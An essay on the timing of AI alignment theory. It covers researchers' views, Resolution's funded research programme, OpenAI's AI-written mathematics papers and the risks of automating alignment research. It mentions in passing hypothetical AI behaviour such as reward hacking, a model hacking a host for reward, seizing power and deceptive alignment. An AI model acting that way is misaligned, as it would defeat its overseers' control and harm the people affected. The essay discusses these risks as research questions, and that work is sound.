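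An object designed to fit a theory can still violate the theory's assumptions. The mathematics of RSA assumes that an attacker sees only the public key and encrypted messages. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a private key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. The mathematics was still correct, and engineers restored its assumption by changing their programs so that the timing no longer revealed the key.

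Learned systems have some parts that people must discover and others that people design. Training finds the weights, and people have to work out what those weights do, much as they had to work out how air behaves. But people design the control program that limits what an agent can reach, the rules of a debate, the loss, and the way step sizes change with width. Theory of these designed parts has less reason to wait for mature experiments. In hyperparameter transfer, for example, engineers changed how they scale networks until the infinite-width theory described them.

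Debate shows that even a designed protocol needs early experiments. Complexity theorists understood the game well before any language model could play it, but experiments with human debaters revealed obfuscated arguments, which the original theorem had not covered. Theorists then changed the rules to deal with them. The experiments were cheap and involved no advanced AI. Theorists needed only one clear counterexample from them, which does not require a mature experimental science.

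### Five views on when to do the theory

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of an AI takeover, comes closest to defending the argument for waiting. She thinks the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce that risk is empirical, measured by either hours of labour or credit for the result. She is sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she has seen, except ARC's, where she declares a conflict of interest. She also thinks there is less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it focus on difficulties she considers less central.

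Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is the kind of work that the argument calls premature, also favours experiments. She holds that researchers need theory to decide which experiments to run and to interpret the results. This is compatible with much of what Cotra says about hours of labour, because a small amount of theory could direct a great deal of experiment. Kosoy has complained that the long-running dispute between the two camps has changed hardly anyone's mind, and says that both sides need to state what evidence would change theirs.

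Nate Soares, who worked on corrigibility, thinks that humanity's chances of aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a science of artificial minds. His reasons are unusual because they give little comfort to either side:

- Understanding how a network works will probably show people how to make it more capable before it shows them how to direct it.
- Without a mature science, regulators cannot tell a real solution from a fake one.
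- A theory of how AI systems think will have to work at the first attempt that matters, when a system first has a real opportunity to seize power.

On the last point, Soares compares laboratory tests to the evidence for Newton's mechanics, which passed thousands of tests and would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. He recommends stopping the development of more capable AI and looking for other routes to a good future, rather than hurrying the theory. He accepts the waiting argument's claim that the science does not exist yet, but rejects its assumption that developers can safely carry on until it does.

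Hoogland would not wait for mature experiments either. He tests the predictions of singular learning theory on networks trained in the usual way, which gives him regularities to check while the experimental science is still young. The risk is that the theory's Bayesian idealisation could mislead him about large models.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he would not bet that watching today's methods fail will show researchers how to fix them. He argues that a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward differs from one that tries to take over the US government mainly in capability, and that nothing "conceptually surprising" has to change in between. In 2016, before the transformer existed, he wrote down a guess at how transformative AI would work, and he thinks it describes the systems of 2026 well. He expects even smaller changes between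 now and broadly superhuman AI. If he is right, the regularities that matter are stable enough to theorise about now.

He also doubts that there will be time later. If existing methods break down, he expects researchers to gain months or years, not decades, and to spend much of that time on emergencies. The AI systems they have by then may still be poor at conceptual research. But he now thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and that he underrated it in 2016. In the discussion of his post, he also gives one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's. He thinks it is fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that an AI takeover would happen anyway because developers applied them badly. In that case, work on applying them better would prevent more harm than a new theory.

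Christiano's argument is strongest on timing. His own forecast from 2016 is some evidence that the regularities are stable, but it is only one successful guess, and it concerned the broad design of AI systems rather than how a trained model generalises, which an alignment theory has to get right.

### The record so far

Theory has so far had little effect on the largest models. Simon and colleagues, who are among its most optimistic advocates, concede that it plays little role in everyday deep learning practice, that most methods came from trial and error, and that deep learning may be more mysterious now than it was ten or twenty years ago. They cannot yet explain why Adam and Muon, the update rules used to train today's language models, work better than plain gradient descent. Non-profits have had no more influence. Resolution's founders write that no existing organisation working on alignment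 theory has yet affected how developers train frontier models.

The theories that developers adopted fit the claim that theory is useful when it starts from something observed. Scaling laws summarise measurements, hyperparameter transfer makes an existing kind of training run more predictable, and DPO simplifies a procedure that companies were already paying for. But each of these also makes models better or cheaper. A method whose only benefit is that a future system won't resist shutdown has few customers today, however good its mathematics. Adoption therefore depends on commercial demand as well as quality, and the record of adoption doesn't show how much each contributed.

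Theorists can also point to ideas that arrived before anyone could test them. Work on deceptive alignment and scalable oversight started as discussion and pencil-and-paper argument, and researchers could run experiments on both as models improved. Those experiments would have been hard to design without the earlier concepts. Supplying the concepts is a weaker kind of success for early theory than a confirmed prediction, but the argument for waiting does not account for it.

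A fair comparison would also hold experimental alignment work to the same standard. One commenter on Christiano's post argues that this work has achieved little either. They suspect that modern models behave much as one would expect from ordinary reinforcement learning for useful skills, and say that recent security incidents occurred at roughly similar rates at companies that invest very different amounts in alignment. Nobody in the discussion offers figures, so this is only an impression.

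### Resolution's bet

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, is the largest attempt so far to develop the theory now and quickly. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory. The institute's alignment team had previously run the Alignment Project, a £30 million scheme to fund alignment research. Resolution plans to do most of its research in-house and to have 40 to 80 staff in two years.

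The founders do not claim that any one theory will probably succeed. They plan a portfolio that covers scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of "personas", meaning simple patterns in how a model behaves. They hope that partial success in one area will fill a gap in another. Singular learning theory, for example, might show when in training to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for, while debate might help people judge what to aim for. Their main reason for wanting one large organisation is that separate groups might exchange ideas only every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligence arrived in a few years. They also want to stay outside the AI companies so that they are free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles.

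Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has backed the plan with a $160 million grant. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base, and the remaining $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Even the base is larger than the £59 million that ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI. The money will pay for researchers, language model use, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. A small part will go to researchers elsewhere.

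Funding alone does not provide experienced researchers. Resolution's founders admit that senior alignment researchers are scarce, that it may compete for them with new organisations, and that it does not plan to train beginners. A portfolio of projects also protects against failure only to the extent that the projects can fail independently. Five independent projects with a 10 per cent chance each would give a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on AI systems that can do good theoretical research, and those systems are not good enough, the chance could be little better than that of a single project.

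That dependence is deliberate. The founders attribute most of the plan's expected value to automation. They say that language models have recently become able to make real progress in mathematics, and that theory provides more ways to check automated research than experiments alone do.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Evidence that models can do research mathematics has grown quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, found by one of its models, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced progress.

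On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an unreleased model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute.

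Nobody outside OpenAI has yet confirmed the main claims. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI has retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes invalidated their results. OpenAI says it has formalised 300 of the main results, rewriting them so that a program called Lean can check every step. Lee warns that some formalisations are faulty, and a colleague of hers found one of the papers so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter on the subject. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, they warned that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the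 purpose of mathematics.

For alignment, it matters less whether people enjoy the proofs. For a guarantee about a control program, a machine-checked proof that nobody has read is nearly as good as an elegant one, as long as people understand the statement and trust the checker. An unread proof is much less useful to someone who wants to understand why networks generalise.

If a theorem takes only a few hours of computing to prove, it matters much less that most early theorems will turn out to be useless, which weakens one part of the argument for waiting. But checking the results still takes a lot of mathematicians' time, and 722 manuscripts have given them plenty to check.

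Experiments are also becoming easier to run, which helps the other side of the argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and benchmarks to measure them. For seven of the failures, they also collected ideas from human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. People had chosen the benchmarks, and the method works only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure.

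### Theory as a filter

When agents produce research faster than people can read it, people need ways to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution's founders argue that alternating between theory and experiment provides two different filters. Suppose one idea in 100 is sound, and each check passes 90 per cent of sound ideas and 10 per cent of unsound ones. After one check, about 8 per cent of the surviving ideas are sound. After two independent checks, 45 per cent are. The founders expect their theories to be simplified models, so an experiment could still raise or lower their confidence even after a formal proof.

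The arithmetic holds only if the two checks make independent errors. If the second makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of sound ideas among those that pass both stays at 8 per cent, however many pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of overlap as one of the main dangers of automated alignment research. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, and training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Two of the four researchers, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are also founders of Resolution, which says it will keep studying how automation could fail.

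Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp ones, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they can't. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what the theorem implies for a real system is fuzzy. Anyone assessing whether the next model is safe to deploy has to make that judgement and combine it with other evidence whose errors may overlap. In most sciences, later work corrects mistaken judgements. Physicists believed in the aether for much of the nineteenth century, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make fuzzy judgements well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to teach them to do so.

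The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar diagnosis in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, but is more hopeful about the order of work. He is optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and which includes formalising the concepts that matter for alignment. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as the long disagreements in philosophy show. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. This version of the waiting argument allows for the shortage of time, because the wait might be short. He admits that the plan fails if building trustworthy automated researchers itself requires a conceptual advance.

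### Choosing the definitions

OpenAI's model attempted problems that people had already defined. Alignment has few such problems. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", nobody has defined a network's beliefs in a way that would support a proof about honesty, and Aligned-PAC leaves its users to specify the population of requirements. If proofs become easy to produce, the work of defining problems will hold up progress. Resolution's founders remark that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

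The choice of definition can decide the result. The strict definition of reward hacking rules out almost every useful proxy when small variations of a policy are available, while the looser one allows a guarantee. A theorem prover could derive both results, but the proofs would give no reason to prefer either definition. The better definition depends on how developers will use the proxy and how much harm they are willing to risk.

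A prover that can choose its own definitions creates a further problem. Suppose it tries 1,000 ways of stating that a system is honest, of which 10 capture what people mean, 300 are too weak and the rest are plainly wrong. Weak statements are easier to prove, so it might prove 80 per cent of the weak ones, 20 per cent of the good ones and none of the wrong ones. A proof checker would accept all 242 proofs, but only two would concern honesty. Theory used as a filter removes invalid reasoning, but it can also make irrelevant results a larger share of what remains.

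Fast provers can also help researchers test definitions before relying on them. For example, someone might propose that a system is honest if its statements never contradict one another. A prover could quickly show that a system meets this condition if it always tells the same lie or never answers. Researchers used to find such flaws slowly, sometimes after publishing, as when a mistaken definition of stability undermined the main theorem in the preprint on prover-estimator debate. With a fast prover, they could test dozens of candidate definitions in an afternoon against a list of cases that any good definition has to get right. Someone still has to write that list, and may miss cases.

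Resolution's answer is to rely on people with good judgement about which questions matter, give them many chances to use it, and record what they do so that models can learn from it. Its founders believe machines can eventually acquire this judgement, but say today's models have less of it than the best human researchers.
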